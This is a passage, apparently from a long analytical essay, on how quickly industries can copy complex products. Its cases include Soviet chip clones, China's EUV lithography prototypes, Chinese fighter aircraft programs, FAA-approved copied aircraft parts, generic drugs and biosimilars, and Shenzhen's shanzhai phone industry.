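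The analyst also cannot see how many chips failed. If a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips survive. If each step ruins one in 1,000, only 37% do. A good chip from the second process can look exactly like one from the first, but it costs more than twice as much to make because so many others are thrown away.

Soviet engineers copied Western processors throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Intel released its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet computer was using a copy by 1979. Intel released the 8086 in 1978, and the Soviet version was ready around 1985. The lag grew from about five years to about seven. Both lags are measured from Intel's release, so they overstate how long the copying took.

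The 8086 had roughly five times as many transistors as the 8080, so copying its layout took more drawing. Its smallest features were also about half the size, and photographs of the chip did not show how to make them. Soviet factories needed better equipment and cleaner rooms, and Western export controls kept them from getting much of the best equipment.

### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Making the most advanced chips now requires machines that pattern silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw finer lines than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of EUV machines, and no customer in China has ever received one.

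An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine uses mirrors. The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, and it bounces off about ten of them on the way to the silicon, so less than 3% arrives. If a copied machine's mirrors reflected 60%, about a fifth as much light would arrive. A single mirror takes the German firm Zeiss months to make.

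Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

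The team had more to work from than the machine itself. It included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and the sources said that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The team also used parts from older ASML machines and from Japanese suppliers. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus if they succeed. They can learn from this how the parts fit together, but not how Zeiss polishes a mirror, and the optics are the prototype's main weakness.

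Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, relays a more sceptical account from Tom's Hardware, which calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because nobody claims that the machine makes chips. Reuters' sources meant that it produces light, while the sceptics mean that it doesn't make chips.

In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a separate prototype of an EUV light source, with 90% Chinese components by its own count, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports its power as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines have used about 250 watts or more since the late 2010s. Exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so each exposure would take about seventeen times as long at 15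 watts as at 250 watts. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has not heard of a factory using it for mass production.

The rival companies' forecasts are longer still. Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that the head of Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimates 10 to 15 years for advanced chipmaking as a whole. Both men have shareholders or customers who would like to hear that no competitor is close. China could also close a 15-year gap in less than 15 years. ASML took 18 years to get from its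 first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019, but China knows that the method works and has former ASML staff to explain how. Even so, Fouquet lists keeping the machine running steadily for long periods among the difficulties, and no prototype has had to do that.

China's older-generation machines are further along, though they also rely on foreign optics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is testing the country's first advanced DUV machine and that the machine contains Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The report also describes the electronics company Huawei as managing the whole effort, investing in suppliers and persuading factories to try their machines. Tupolev did a similar job for the Tu-4 but had more power over the suppliers.

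Knowing the full production process doesn't make production fast either. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), ASML had planned capacity for 110 a year by 2028 and hoped to add perhaps a dozen more. Output would then double about every 2.3 years, and ASML's CEO, Christophe Fouquet, says this won't meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML already has the designs, staff, suppliers and customers, so a company copying its machines would be unlikely to grow faster at first.

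### Has complexity removed the imitator's advantage?

Gilli and Gilli think cases like these are part of a long trend. They argue that an imitator saves time only if it can build absorptive capacity cheaply and foreign knowledge spreads easily. In their view, both conditions held before the First World War, but growing complexity has since undermined them. A modern weapon needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and workers that civilian industry can't supply, and thousands of engineers each hold a small piece of the knowledge, so a spy or defector can bring only a fraction of it.

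John Walker's spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. The Soviet Union couldn't use it at first, because making the propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any it could build. In the early 1980s it bought such machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules.

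Gilli and Gilli's naval case begins in 1906, when Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose main guns were all large. It made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little experience of building advanced warships, and its navy had ignored early reports of the new design, but they find that Germany copied the ship within three to five years and soon surpassed it in armour and some other respects.

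China began work on its J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s, aiming to match the American F-22. It had far more help than Germany. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. The J-20 still took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 even when it did so in 2017.

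They also conclude that imitation made the J-20 only 14 to 20% cheaper than the F-22, but the prices they give, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30%.

### Doubts about the counts and the cases

Gilli and Gilli measure complexity partly by counting components. They write that a combat aircraft had hundreds in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29, a heavy bomber of the early 1940s, had about 105,000 parts. It was much bigger than a fighter, but even a small metal aircraft of the 1930s had thousands of parts, so "hundreds" probably refers to larger assemblies. If so, and if the 2010s figure counts individual parts, much of the growth comes from the change in counting.

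The number of parts is not quite three times the B-29's. The number of possible pairs of parts that might interfere with each other grows roughly with the square of the part count, so it is about eight times as large. But the Tu-4 flew 23 months after the order to copy the B-29, so the increase alone can't explain why China needed twenty years.

Fighter software has grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Anyone who steals the complete file can copy it perfectly, which is not true of a turbine blade. The hard parts are getting all of the code and making it run on different hardware in a different airframe. An exact clone would avoid the second problem, so its software could be easier to reproduce than its physical parts.

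Germany and China also differed in industrial strength, not only in era. Germany in 1906 had some of the best steel and chemical firms in the world, and they helped it to catch up in armour and guns. China in the 1990s was building combat aircraft from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. A weaker industry would have been slower in any century. Gilli and Gilli anticipate this objection, arguing that both countries started well behind in the particular industry and that China had more money and much better access to foreign technology. A better test would be a country as advanced as the originator, and they use the United States itself. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of what the original fleet cost to buy. The estimate supports their claim that know-how and tooling decay,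 though developing a new fighter would cost far more.

The scholars Gilli and Gilli criticised included Michael Horowitz, who later pushed for the LUCAS drone at the Pentagon. Horowitz had written that copying a specific technology isn't difficult, and that commercial advances could help armed forces reverse-engineer each other's systems quickly. *International Security* published responses from him and Shahryar Pasandideh, with a reply from Gilli and Gilli, as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The two sides differ partly because they focus on different weapons. LUCAS fits Horowitz's view. Gilli and Gilli's thesis is about submarines and stealth fighters, and they themselves describe some missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated.

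Chinese military aviation has done better since 2019 than Gilli and Gilli's tone suggested. They doubted whether the J-20's intended engine would ever be adequate, but the engine entered production in 2023. By most outside estimates, China now has more J-20s than the United States ever built F-22s. A second stealth fighter, the J-35, has taken off from an aircraft carrier, and in December 2024 onlookers filmed two new tailless combat aircraft flying over China. Gilli and Gilli had claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time its rivals had taken, not that it would fail. The J-20's twenty years of development still fit that claim. The new tailless aircraft fit it less well, because no American equivalent was in service for China to copy.

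## Testing and approving the copy

After a copied fighter has taken off, circled the airfield and landed for the first time, its builders know that it works once, in good weather, at a modest speed. They don't know whether it will last a thousand landings, how it handles a tight turn at full power, or whether the pilot can escape from it alive. An air force wants to know all of this before it accepts the aircraft, and finding out requires running the aircraft, which takes time.

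### Why proof takes running time

Suppose an air force will accept an engine only if it fails less than once in 1,000 running hours. If failures happen at random, an engine with a failure rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λn) of running for n hours without a failure. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ, so testers who want to be 95% confident that the engine meets the standard need about 3,000 hours without a failure. One engine running day and night would take about four months, and ten engines could do it in less than two weeks.

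Running more engines wouldn't reveal faults that come with age. If the blades always break at 500 hours, a test of ten engines for 300 hours each will miss the problem. And if one engine fails, the testers must decide whether it was bad luck or bad design. If they call it bad luck, they need about 4,700 hours in total to reach the same confidence. If they blame the design, the engine goes back to the process or materials stage, and the count of test hours restarts at zero.

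Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing by making the test harsher. Metal slowly cracks under repeated loads, a process called fatigue, and bigger loads sharply reduce the number it survives. For many aluminium parts, that number is roughly proportional to 1/S⁵, where S is the stress, so raising the stress by 20% cuts the test to about 40% of its length. But a single heavy load can also slow the growth of an existing crack, so a harsher test sometimes overstates how long a part will last in ordinary use.

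Pilots have to approach the limits of speed and height in steps, because engineers need to check for dangerous vibration after each one. Extra aircraft help with jobs that don't depend on each other, such as gun and radar trials. *China's Air Force Enters the 21st Century* (Allen, Krumel and Pollack, 1995) puts the usual Chinese flight-test phase at four to five years with four or five prototypes. Training the pilots and mechanics took another six to twelve months, and so did building the 10 to 15 aircraft needed to begin equipping the first units.

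China's J-8 fighter had only two prototypes. It first flew in June 1969, and the government didn't approve it until December 1979. The factory built five prototypes of the improved J-8II, partly to speed up testing. The J-8II first flew in June 1984 and was in production by the end of the decade. It was also a second attempt by more experienced people, so the extra prototypes explain only part of the difference.

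### The J-5 and the J-7

China made the J-5, its version of the Soviet MiG-17 fighter, with full Soviet help. The Soviet Union supplied two complete aircraft, the manufacturing documents and 15 kits of parts. China chose the MiG-17 in October 1954, and the first J-5 flew on 19 July 1956. According to Saunders and Wiseman, this was well ahead of the original target of late 1957. Allen and colleagues report that the Shenyang factory had built 767 by 1959.

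The 21 months to the first flight don't include the three and a half years that China had already spent preparing to make the older MiG-15. Early J-5s also contained many Soviet components. Soviet pilots had tested the design, and Soviet inspectors had presumably approved the components, so the Chinese testers mainly had to check that Shenyang had followed the instructions.

The J-7 is a copy of the MiG-21. The Soviet Union agreed to license it in 1961 (a few accounts say 1962), after its advisers had already left China. It sent three complete aircraft and 20 kits, but cooperation ended before all the documents arrived. According to AirVectors, an aviation-history website, the Chinese found so many errors in the documents they did receive that they suspected sabotage. The Russians denied it, and the denial is credible, according to AirVectors, because the specifications for any complicated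 product contain mistakes. If the licence had still been in force, the factory could have asked the Soviet Union about each one.

*Chengdu J-7*, an online encyclopedia article, says that Chinese engineers solved 249 major problems and recreated eight missing technical documents. They began assembling the first aircraft from Chinese-made parts in early 1964, and it flew on 17 January 1966. China Daily's *This Day, That Year* (2019) reports that the military certified the J-7 as operational in June 1967, 17 months after the first flight. Certification was quick but seems to have meant little, since China built fewer than 100 J-7s between 1967 and 1979, by Allen and colleagues' count.

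The worst fault was in the pilot's escape system. On early MiG-21s the canopy ejected with the seat to shield the pilot from the wind. The Soviet Union dropped this design from later models, but China had copied aircraft that used it, and the Chinese version was dangerously unreliable. The fault would not have shown up on a normal flight. *Chengdu J-7 "Fishcan" Variants, History, Design, Performance & Discussion*, a history posted on a gaming forum, says the replacement took 27 months, from May 1977 to August 1979, and more than 300 tests to develop. The post gives no sources, but the figures are plausible for a device that has to work first time at any speed.

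Other faults appeared only in service. According to the encyclopedia article, trouble with the hydraulics, which move the control surfaces, grounded up to 70% of the aircraft in some squadrons. The engine originally needed an overhaul every 100 hours. The J-7II, which first flew on 30 December 1978, had a new seat and an engine that ran for 200 hours between overhauls. According to *MiG-21 FISHBED*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the government approved the J-7II for production in September 1979. That was 18 years after the licence and nearly 14 after the original J-7 first flew.

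### How much of the delay was political

China's Cultural Revolution, the campaign in which Mao's followers attacked managers and engineers as class enemies, began in 1966, four months after the J-7 first flew, and lasted ten years. It could explain much of the aircraft's slow progress from then on, but not the five years before the first flight.

Political pressure certainly ruined other aircraft. China had complete drawings for the J-6, its copy of the MiG-19, and some Soviet help at the start, but these did not make up for poor inspection. During the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign begun in 1958, the factory abandoned Soviet inspection rules in favour of quantity. The aircraft it built were poor, and the air force received none of them. Production recovered in 1963, but quality problems returned during the Cultural Revolution. Allen and colleagues write that the factory had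 to recall and rebuild almost every J-6 it had made between 1966 and 1970.

Heymann (1975), in *China's Approach to Technology Acquisition*, thought the Cultural Revolution had disrupted aircraft production only briefly. He gave more weight to the Soviet withdrawal and to a decision, apparently in late 1959, to favour nuclear weapons and rockets over aircraft. Heymann was writing from outside China during the turmoil, and the recall of the J-6s suggests that he underestimated the disruption. But he was probably right that aircraft had a lower priority. The air force already had the J-6 and showed little interest in the early J-7. Allen and colleagues say that the J-7 program got the money and high-level support it needed only after the 1979 border war with Vietnam exposed the air force's weaknesses.

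A later MiG-21 copy, the J-7III, gives a rough idea of how long the work took without the turmoil. Design began in 1981, and the aircraft flew in April 1984. Series production began in 1989, or possibly as late as 1992, the year FAS gives for its entry into service. That is five to eight years from first flight to regular production or use, compared with nearly 14 from the J-7's first flight to the J-7II's approval. By this crude comparison, politics, neglect and inexperience delayed the J-7 by about six to nine years. The J-7III was still a disappointment. It was too heavy, and China built only a few dozen before trying a revised version, which also failed.

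| Aircraft | Clock starts at | First flight | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-5, from the MiG-17 | Decision to build it, October 1954 | July 1956 (21 months) | First deliveries, autumn 1956 (2 years) |
| J-7, from the MiG-21 | Licence, 1961 | January 1966 (5 years) | Improved J-7II approved, September 1979 (18 years) |
| J-7III, from a later MiG-21 | Start of design, 1981 | April 1984 (3 years) | Series production, 1989 (8 years) |
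| J-15, from the Su-33 | Purchase of a prototype, about 2000 | August 2009 (9 years) | First carrier landing, November 2012 (12 years) |

### The J-11B and the J-15

In 1996 Russia licensed China to build 200 Su-27 fighters, starting from kits. Shenyang assembled the first two so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. The factory finished only five in its first three years, but Saunders and Wiseman judged its work to be of high quality by 2002. Shenyang therefore took six years to learn to assemble a proven aircraft from ready-made parts.

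Shenyang then developed the J-11B, which has the same airframe but Chinese radar, hydraulics, brakes, power supply and oxygen system. Shenyang took four years to produce three prototypes. The Su-27 had been in Soviet service since 1985, and China had flown its own since 1992, so the testers had little to learn about the basic shape. They had to test each new system separately and then all of them together, because a radar that works on the bench may fail when it shares a power supply with the other systems. Sources in the Chinese industry said that about 90% of the parts and subsystems were Chinese designs, but the engine was still Russian. Since 2008 Russian authorities have arrested Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle Su-27 spares across the border, which makes Saunders and Wiseman wonder whether the 90% figure is accurate.

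China had much less to work from when it developed the J-15 naval fighter, a single prototype of the Russian Su-33 that it bought from Ukraine in about 2000. A team with only one aircraft can't load the wing until it breaks and still have an aircraft to fly. A prototype may also lack the originator's later changes. The J-15 reportedly first flew in August 2009 and first landed on an aircraft carrier in November 2012. In April 2016, more than six years after that first flight, a pilot, Zhang Chao, died after the flight controls failed during a practice landing ashore.

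### Copied aircraft parts

In the United States, a company can legally copy a spare part for someone else's aircraft and sell it to airlines if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves. Some applicants have a licence and can show that their part is identical to the original. Others, who never see the originator's data, buy several genuine parts, measure them, identify the materials and write their own drawings. They then use tests and calculations to show that the part meets the same safety rules. The FAA also checks that the applicant's factory can make every part to the same standard.

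These applicants can't see what range of sizes the originator allowed, so the safe choice is to allow no more variation than they found among the genuine parts. This limit may be stricter than necessary, but it means they don't have to prove that a looser fit is safe.

The amount of testing depends on what would happen if the part failed. A cabin fitting may need little more than drawings, a materials report and a comparison with the original. A turbine blade needs long engine runs, and copies of the spinning discs that hold the blades are rare, because a broken disc can tear through the aircraft. A simple part takes months and costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a highly stressed engine part can take years and cost millions. These are only orders of magnitude, since firms rarely publish the cost of a single part. HEICO, a Florida company that is the best-known maker of copied aircraft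 parts, wins approval for hundreds of new ones in a typical year.

Engine makers object that a copied part can change the loads on the parts around it in ways that only the original manufacturer can assess. This objection is somewhat reasonable for a blade, but much less so for a seat bracket. These approvals are fast mainly because everything around the copied part is already certified. The J-7's engineers did not have this advantage, since almost every part was new to their factories.

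### Generic drugs and biosimilars

Drugs vary even more widely in how much testing a copy needs. A generic is a copy of a simple drug whose molecule a chemist can identify exactly. The copier has to prove only that its tablet delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood, not that the drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a study in which healthy volunteers, typically a few dozen, take both products at different times. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average blood levels has to fall between 80% and 125%.

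This rule does not let a generic be 20% weaker, because the whole interval has to fit inside the limits. In 2009, FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 of these studies and found that total exposure to the drug differed by less than 4% on average.

The volunteers have to clear the first product from their bodies before they take the second, which usually means waiting at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, so about 3% remains after five. The wait is two and a half days for a drug with a half-life of 12 hours and 40 days for one with a half-life of eight days, and recruiting more people doesn't shorten it.

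Biological medicines, such as antibodies, are large proteins that living cells make. The cells attach sugars to the protein in a pattern that depends on the cells and on how the factory feeds them. The original manufacturer doesn't share its cells, so a copier has to develop its own and adjust the process until the product closely matches. The original product also varies between batches, so the copier buys many batches over several years to learn the normal range, much as the maker of a copied aircraft part measures several genuine ones. Regulators call the result a biosimilar because the match is never exact.

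The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a simple generic drug took three to five years and $1 million to $5 million to develop, and a biosimilar took eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million. Much of the money for a biosimilar went to clinical studies, including a trial in several hundred patients to confirm that the copy worked as well as the original.

In October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would drop this trial for many biosimilars. The agency said the trials took one to three years, cost $24 million on average and were less sensitive than laboratory comparisons. If the original helps 60% of patients and the copy only 55%, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas a laboratory can detect a small change in the protein's sugars from a few vials.

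The FDA would still want a study of blood levels in people. It limits the change to highly purified proteins that laboratories can characterise well. Blood levels reveal little about medicines that act locally, such as injections into the eye, so these may still need a trial. The agency also said it would generally stop asking for separate studies of patients who switch between the original and the copy.

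If the trial took one to three years of an eight-to-ten-year project, dropping it would save between a tenth and a bit over a third of the time, and less if the company was preparing its factory during the trial. The company would still need years to develop the cells and the process.

### Which tests can go faster

| What the test has to show | Do more specimens shorten it? | Can calculation replace it? |
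|---|---|---|
| Random failures are rare | Yes, almost in proportion | Seldom |
| Wear and fatigue appear late enough | No, but harsher loads do | Partly, for familiar materials |
| The aircraft is safe at its limits | Only for jobs that don't depend on each other | Partly, but pilots still have to check |
| A drug reaches the blood as the original does | No | For some tablets, with a laboratory dissolving test |
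| A drug keeps on the shelf | No, but heat does | Partly |

Calculation works best when engineers already have test results for the same material and the same kind of failure. The originator usually has these results. A copier working with an unfamiliar alloy or process has to run the tests before a model can reduce the number of later tests.

The copier has one shortcut, which is to run the original and the copy side by side until both fail. This shows whether the copy lasts as long, even if nobody knows what loads the originator designed for, but it requires enough specimens to destroy. Tupolev's team did something similar when it compared suppliers' samples for the Tu-4 with the American parts.

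Regulators also let some products into use while the slow tests continue. A company applying to sell a generic tablet in the United States typically submits six months of storage results, some from samples kept at 40 °C, and the FDA can allow a two-year shelf life based on them. The company keeps testing samples as they age. Early approval doesn't help if the early tests were too weak, as the Chinese air force found when it approved the WS-10 engine years before it was reliable.

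Similarly, the FAA can certify a large airliner before its fatigue test ends. In this test, the manufacturer puts a complete airframe in a rig that bends and pressurises it as flying would. Until the test ends, no airliner of that type may make more than half as many flights as the rig has simulated. If the rig has simulated 20,000 flights, an aircraft that makes 2,000 a year can serve for five years. The rig can simulate many flights a day, so it normally stays well ahead of the airliners in service. If a serious crack appears in the test airframe, the manufacturer may have to repair every aircraft it has already delivered.

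## Shenzhen phones, where the parts were for sale

In the 2000s, thousands of small firms in Shenzhen, the manufacturing city next to Hong Kong, sold mobile phones they had developed in months or even weeks. Most of the firms skipped the official tests. Many had fewer than thirty employees, and very few could have designed a phone's main chip. People called the phones *shanzhai*, Chinese for "mountain fortress", after the bandits' hideout in a classic novel.

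Some shanzhai phones were plain counterfeits, with names such as Nckia, Scny and HiPhone. But Gao (2011), in *The Informal Economy in the Era of Information Revolution and Globalization*, reports an estimate that only 20% to 30% copied a famous brand's appearance and trademark. In the trade, "shanzhai" covered any phone whose maker hadn't registered its business, paid its taxes or sent its models to the state test centre. Many had features that the big brands neglected, such as slots for several SIM cards, very loud speakers, or an ultraviolet lamp for checking banknotes.

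### How a small firm made a phone

Companies such as Nokia and Motorola wrote their own phone software and designed their own circuit boards, which kept small firms out of the business. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designed chips for DVD players, began work on a phone chip in 2001 and brought it to mainland China in 2003. *Platforms, Network Effects and Small Business Dynamics in China* (Ding and Pan, 2011) is the best account of what followed, and it draws on interviews with people in the Shenzhen trade from September 2010 to February 2011.

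MediaTek's chip handled both the radio link to the network and the phone's music and pictures. Its software included the operating system, a music player and a camera driver. Most small firms still couldn't design a phone around the chip, so MediaTek added a reference design (a worked example of a complete circuit board), along with the software's source code and design notes.

Other firms did most of the remaining work:

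| Work | Who did it | Number of firms around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, basic software, reference design | MediaTek and a few rivals | A handful |
| Finished circuit board | Design houses in Shenzhen and Shanghai | About 500 |
| Buying components for the board | Purchasing agents, for a 2–3% commission | About 100 |
| Choosing the features, ordering the case, buying the screen and camera, arranging assembly and sale | Integrators, the firms that sold the phones | About 2,000 |

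The figures for design houses and integrators are estimates by a Shenzhen semiconductor trade association. It estimated that 1,650 of the 2,000 integrators had 5 to 30 staff.

A design house often sold the same board to several integrators. *Designed in Shenzhen*, by Lindtner, Greenspan and Li, closely follows one design house that produced about 130 boards a year. It gave them to potential customers for free, along with the circuit diagrams and component lists, because its parent company made its money by selling the components.

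The integrator then needed a mould, the metal tool that shapes molten plastic into the phone's case. Ding and Pan put the price of a mould at 150,000 to 300,000 yuan (about $22,000 to $44,000 at the time) and call it an integrator's largest risk. Integrators could share a mould or buy a popular phone body ready-made. Almost everything else came from nearby. According to Gao, suppliers of more than 200 phone parts worked within 20 kilometres of one another, and a supplier could replace a faulty part within an hour of a phone call.

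Because the parts were for sale, little remained of the five stages of copying. Nobody had to identify a material, because the suppliers already knew what their parts were made of. The only shape left to copy was the outside of the phone, and the process stage had shrunk to making the mould. Only about 350 integrators had government permission to make phones. Most of the others tested their phones themselves, which saved 250,000 yuan and 20 days per model. Gao writes that under an earlier system, official testing could take three months, about a fifth of the roughly 14 months a model stayed on the market.

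Each new phone did, however, start with a core that many other firms had already debugged. When a licensed design house found a fault in MediaTek's software, MediaTek helped fix it and passed the correction on to the others. Gao quotes an industry source who says the share of Chinese-made phones returned for repair fell from 20% in 2002 to 4–5% by about 2009.

### From idea to sale

| Date | Reported time | Where the figure comes from |
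|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,000 days | Trade writer quoted by Gao |
| 2003 | 100 days | The same |
| 2003 | 3 to 4 months with MediaTek's chip, 6 to 12 with others | MediaTek manager interviewed in 2006 |
| 2008 | 30 days | Trade writer quoted by Gao |
| 2009 | 15 days | The same, as "one estimate" |
| 2015 | 29 days from concept to a design ready for production | Lindtner and colleagues, from fieldwork and interviews |
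| 2016 | 2 to 3 months | V&A's *UAOD Part 7* (2016), from a London museum's exhibition on Shenzhen |

The 15 days can't be typical. Gao also reports that the slowest step, making the mould, took a couple of weeks in Shenzhen, compared with several months elsewhere. Even the Shenzhen time would leave no time for anything else. The total development cost in the same estimate is 150,000 yuan, which is what the cheapest new mould cost alone. The estimate is probably for a phone in an existing case.

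MediaTek's comparison is more useful because it covers the same work in the same year with different chips. But it probably overstates the gap. The manager had a product to sell, and the quick design house belonged to MediaTek, so its engineers could presumably get help that ordinary customers couldn't.

The time fell so far after 2001, even though phones hadn't become simpler, because firms could now buy what they previously had to develop or commission.

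### How many phones, and at what price

Estimates of the number of shanzhai phones in 2008 agree fairly well. *Shanzhai ("Bandit") Mobile Phone Companies* (Hoyt, Lee and colleagues, 2010), a Stanford business school case, gives about 150 million, a tenth of the world market. The chip analyst Linley Gwennap, quoted by Sramana Mitra, counted chips and also arrived at 150 million. Gao gives 100 to 150 million.

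Ding and Pan estimate at least 400 million shanzhai phones for 2010. They took the 590 million chips supplied to Chinese phone makers and subtracted the 184 million that went to the ten largest local brands, which treats every smaller company as a shanzhai maker. The writer Greg Lindsay, quoted by Isidor's Fugue (2011), says that nearly half of MediaTek's 500 million chips that year went to shanzhai firms. That implies fewer than 250 million shanzhai phones with chips from MediaTek, the dominant supplier. I trust the 2010 figure only to within a factor of two.

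The firms are even harder to count. On a trip, the American hardware engineer Andrew Huang heard an estimate of 300 organisations, which he repeated in *Tech Trend*, a 2009 post on his blog, bunnie studios. The trade association's figure was 2,000 integrators. Huang also heard of a shop with under 250 employees that made over 200,000 phones a month. That is more than 800 phones per employee each month, which is possible only if other firms make nearly all the parts.

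Shanzhai phones sold for as little as $20 in 2009, according to a New York Times report quoted by China Digital Times, and for about 200 yuan ($30) on average in 2010, according to Ding and Pan. A typical integrator made about 10 yuan profit on a 200-yuan phone.

Lindsay says that MediaTek sold only 3 million phone chips in 2004, so its sales doubled about every ten months for six years. Few factory products have grown so fast. MediaTek could grow at that rate because it began with almost no sales, and because it only designs chips and pays other companies, whose factories already existed, to make them. Within China its shipments rose from 121 million in 2007 to 430 million in 2010, doubling about every 20 months.

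### Copying only the outside

Gao writes that copying was confined to appearance and trademarks because nobody can learn the design of a phone's chip and software by reverse engineering. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's processors, so this is not always impossible. But those copies took years, and a firm with thirty employees and a 14-month product life had no reason to try.

Huang later showed how hard even part of the job is. He and a colleague reverse-engineered the MT6260, a MediaTek chip that was in many $10 shanzhai phones, according to *Fernvale*, their account of the project. Even with some documentation, they couldn't hope to work out the whole chip, according to Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering a Superior Chinese Product* (2015). They aimed, after a year, to have it running as a simple controller for hobby electronics, and gave up on using it as a phone. They were also learning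 only how to program a chip they could buy, which is far easier than learning how to make one.

Gao repeats a Korean newspaper's story that Samsung tested the "Anycat", a copy of one of its touch-screen phones, and found that it worked as well as the original. If so, this is because its functions came from the firms that made the chip and the screen, without anyone reproducing Samsung's electronics. Ding and Pan warn that such copies often performed very differently from the originals.

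Lindtner and colleagues describe a Shenzhen manager whose developers put a slightly altered copy of the iPad on sale in China before Apple had released the original in the United States, so they couldn't have bought one to copy. Apple had shown the iPad publicly about nine weeks before its release. Photographs and dimensions would have been enough for the case, and the inside didn't have to match.

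The design houses did need skilled people. Most of their founders came, directly or indirectly, from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE or from Motorola's Chinese subsidiary. More than 90% of the houses founded in a first wave in 1999 went bankrupt, while most of those founded in 2004 survived. Founders in both waves came from much the same companies, so the chip that MediaTek started selling between the waves is a likely reason the later houses did better, though demand for phones had grown too. Shenzhen's parts suppliers also had experience from the 1990s, when they served hundreds of small makers of video disc players, who likewise bought ready-made designs.

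### The end of the boom

About a third of the integrators went bankrupt or left the business between the end of 2010 and the middle of 2011. Ding and Pan heard this as they were finishing their paper and could not explain it, but they point out that firms with so little invested can leave as easily as they enter.

One cause was that the same chips became available to better-known companies. In October 2011, Electronics360 (2011) took apart a Lenovo smartphone built around a MediaTek chip, the first smartphone its analysts had seen with less than $100 worth of materials. By 2012, small Shenzhen makers were complaining that MediaTek had deserted them for legitimate brands, according to a press report reposted by sham88sg (2012). Smartphones probably also favoured larger companies because buyers expect software updates, which a firm of ten people would struggle to provide.

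Other shanzhai makers became legitimate brands. The government had replaced its licences with a registration system that required 20 to 30 million yuan of capital, down from 200 million. Ding and Pan count OPPO and four other former shanzhai makers among China's ten largest local phone brands in 2010. Lindtner and colleagues say Xiaomi grew by using the shanzhai industry's suppliers. It became a brand that many Chinese people were proud of. In Africa, the Shenzhen company Transsion built the leading phone business with brands such as Tecno and itel. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures thought shanzhai smartphones still had buyers there after Chinese customers began to prefer brands.

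The suppliers went on to other products. From 2010, years before the Apple Watch, about thirty Shenzhen companies were selling smartwatches built, like the phones, from shared boards and cases. Foreign start-ups also came to Shenzhen, but they were slower. Those that Lindtner and colleagues interviewed typically spent several months meeting with factories, often weekly, and changing their designs until the factories could make them. A start-up with a new kind of lamp could need longer than a local firm with another phone because no one was selling a proven board and case for the lamp.

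These times are about ten years old. Shenzhen's factories have had a lot of practice since then, and design software has improved, so I would guess a similar product takes no more time in 2026, but I wouldn't give a figure.

### The deepest component

Suppose a phone has 200 parts, and a capable firm could learn to make 199 of them in two weeks each but would need two years for the chip. With enough people to work on all the parts in parallel, the firm needs two years. Buying the 199 easy parts would save a great deal of labour but no time, while buying only the chip would cut the time to two weeks.

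In general, the speed of copying depends on the deepest component that the copier must make itself. A component is deep if making it requires a long chain of skills, materials and machines that the copier doesn't yet have. A turbine blade is deeper than a keyboard, though the keyboard has more parts. The phone industry shows the pattern well, because different firms stopped at different depths:

| Deepest thing the firm made itself | Example | Time |
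|---|---|---|
| A phone built on an existing board | Integrators, 2008 to 2015 | About a month |
| A circuit board, from a reference design | MediaTek's own design house, 2003 | 3 to 4 months |
| A circuit board and more of the software | Users of other chips, 2003 | 6 to 12 months |
| The chip's design and its software | MediaTek, 2001 to 2003 | About 2 years |
| The chip itself, including the production process | Soviet copy of Intel's 8086 | About 7 years after Intel's release |

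The times are only roughly comparable, because the Soviet figure includes any delay before the work started, and MediaTek was developing a new chip and already had years of experience with similar ones. Still, each step down added months or years.

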